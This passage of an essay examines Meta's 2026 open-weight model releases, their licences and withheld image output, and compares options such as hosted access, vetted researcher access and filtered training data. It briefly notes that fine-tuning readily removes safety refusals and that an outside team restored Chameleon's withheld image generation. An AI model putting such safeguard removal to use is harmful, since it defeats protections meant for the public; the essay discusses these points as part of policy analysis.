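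Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. It accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which cites Hugging Face's technical description. Its licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model through an online service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Everyone else can build products on it without paying.

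Meta's image generator, Muse Image, is a separate model that the company has kept on its own servers. On its developer site, Meta lists Muse Glimmer as open-weight and charges one cent per picture for Muse Image.

| Model | Takes in | Produces | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, as published in 2024 | Text, images | Text | Research only |
| Muse Glimmer | Text, images, video | Text | Apache 2.0 |
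| Muse Spark Open | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Free, except for larger companies that sell access |
| Muse Image | Text, images | Images | Hosted by Meta, one cent an image through its developer service |

The two open models resemble the public Chameleon in the table because they accept images and answer in text, but it is less clear that Meta has withheld anything from them. In April, Fortune described the hosted Muse Spark as able to output images as well as text. If Fortune was right, Meta has withheld image output from Muse Spark Open, and someone may soon try to find it.

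Fortune was probably describing what users could do in Meta's app. Meta's developer site says that Muse Spark "perceives" video, images and documents, and doesn't mention image generation. When Meta launched Muse Image, Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Image & Muse Video* described it as working with Muse Spark, which would be odd if Muse Spark could already generate images. Most likely, Muse Spark never had image output and Meta kept Muse Image to itself.

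Muse Glimmer's encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that go straight into the text decoder. Unlike Chameleon, it has no image codes for the output head to score. An outsider couldn't repeat the Anole experiment on it, because there are no image rows to train. They would have to add an output mode instead. Hugging Face says that fully fine-tuning Muse Glimmer takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, while a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights can run on one. A university could afford that, but a person who only wanted pictures would do better to download an image generator.

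Meta's stated reasons mostly explain why it publishes weights. Fortune (2026) reported that, in an essay accompanying Muse Glimmer, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to compete with Chinese ones. These are reasons to release a model that writes good software, but they would also apply to Muse Image, which Meta has not published. The simplest explanation is money, since few people would pay a cent per picture if they could run the model themselves. Meta may also worry about what pictures people would make.

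Meta has said more about safety this time. According to Verdict, it evaluated Muse Glimmer specifically for open-weight release. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them on their own, and that Meta said the model had met its criteria for release. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* attributes the information about the extra training to a post on the blog of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The post said the training was meant to make the model harder to misuse even when no other guardrails are in place.

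Extra training is a sensible precaution against people who run the model unmodified, but a weak one against people who fine-tune it, given how easily OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss. Meta says its protections for the hosted Muse Spark cover the training data, safety training and product guardrails. Of these, only the guardrails stay entirely under Meta's control, and a downloaded model doesn't include them.

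Meta's release decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that images are the dangerous output. In 2024 it withheld image output from a model that drew badly and wrote no better than an ordinary chatbot of its size. In 2026 it released the text output of a model whose hosted predecessor had worried Meta's own assessors before safeguards were added. The 2026 decision may still be reasonable if the extra training works or if Chinese models had already made the same abilities available.

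### Other ways to release a model

A developer could publish the image output too, and try to make it safe. Freepik, a stock image company, did this in April 2025 with F Lite, a ten-billion-parameter image generator. It trained F Lite on about 80 million licensed, non-explicit pictures from its own collection, as Neowin's *Freepik drops F Lite, an AI image generator* (2025) reports. People can download the model, sell what they make with it and fine-tune it on their own data.

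Filtering unwanted images out of the training data should hold up better than training a model to refuse requests. But permission to fine-tune lets anyone supply the missing images, and teaching an existing image generator a new subject takes far fewer images than training one from scratch. Meta would have had to filter Chameleon's images before a very expensive training run, so it couldn't have chosen this method at the last minute.

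Meta offers Muse Image through an interface, which gives the company the same kind of control over it that OpenAI has over ChatGPT. Pictures made in Meta's AI app and on its website carry an invisible watermark called Content Seal, which the company says survives cropping, compression and screenshots.

Keeping control of a model doesn't guarantee that a company will use that control well. Meta's Muse Image launched with a feature that lets users name any public Instagram account and generate pictures of its owner. The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* reports that the feature is on by default and doesn't require the owner's consent. Owners can opt out, but this doesn't remove pictures that other people have already made. Meta made it easier to generate pictures of a stranger than the Anole team did, although Meta's filters presumably block the worst requests.

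An interface lets researchers answer only some questions about a model. They can measure how often Muse Image refuses requests, though at a cent a picture, a test of 100,000 requests would cost $1,000. They can't look inside the model or fine-tune it, and they can't repeat an earlier experiment once Meta has replaced the version they tested.

Giving the complete model to vetted researchers would answer most of these complaints. They could study the image output properly, and Meta would know who they were, which would make a licence much easier to enforce. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a researcher, and a well-known university would qualify more easily than a capable amateur. Leaks are the larger problem. Meta asked researchers to apply for its first LLaMA model in 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. One leak is enough to make a model public,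 and the risk grows with the number of recipients, so a few dozen laboratories might keep the weights private when several thousand applicants could not.

Releasing nothing is the only sure way to keep the public from misusing a model's weights, but other people may still build something similar. Meta had described Chameleon's design in a paper the month before the release, and the Lumina team later trained a comparable image generator from scratch. For a model as modest as Chameleon, publishing nothing would have held back a lot of research while preventing very little harm.

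Meta could probably have released all of Chameleon in 2024 without much effect on misuse, because the model's images added little to what forgers already had. If it was unsure, it could have first given a few laboratories access to the image output for a fixed test period. Meta announced that it was not releasing image generation "at this time", which suggests that it meant to decide later. The Anole team enabled image generation in July, before Meta had decided.
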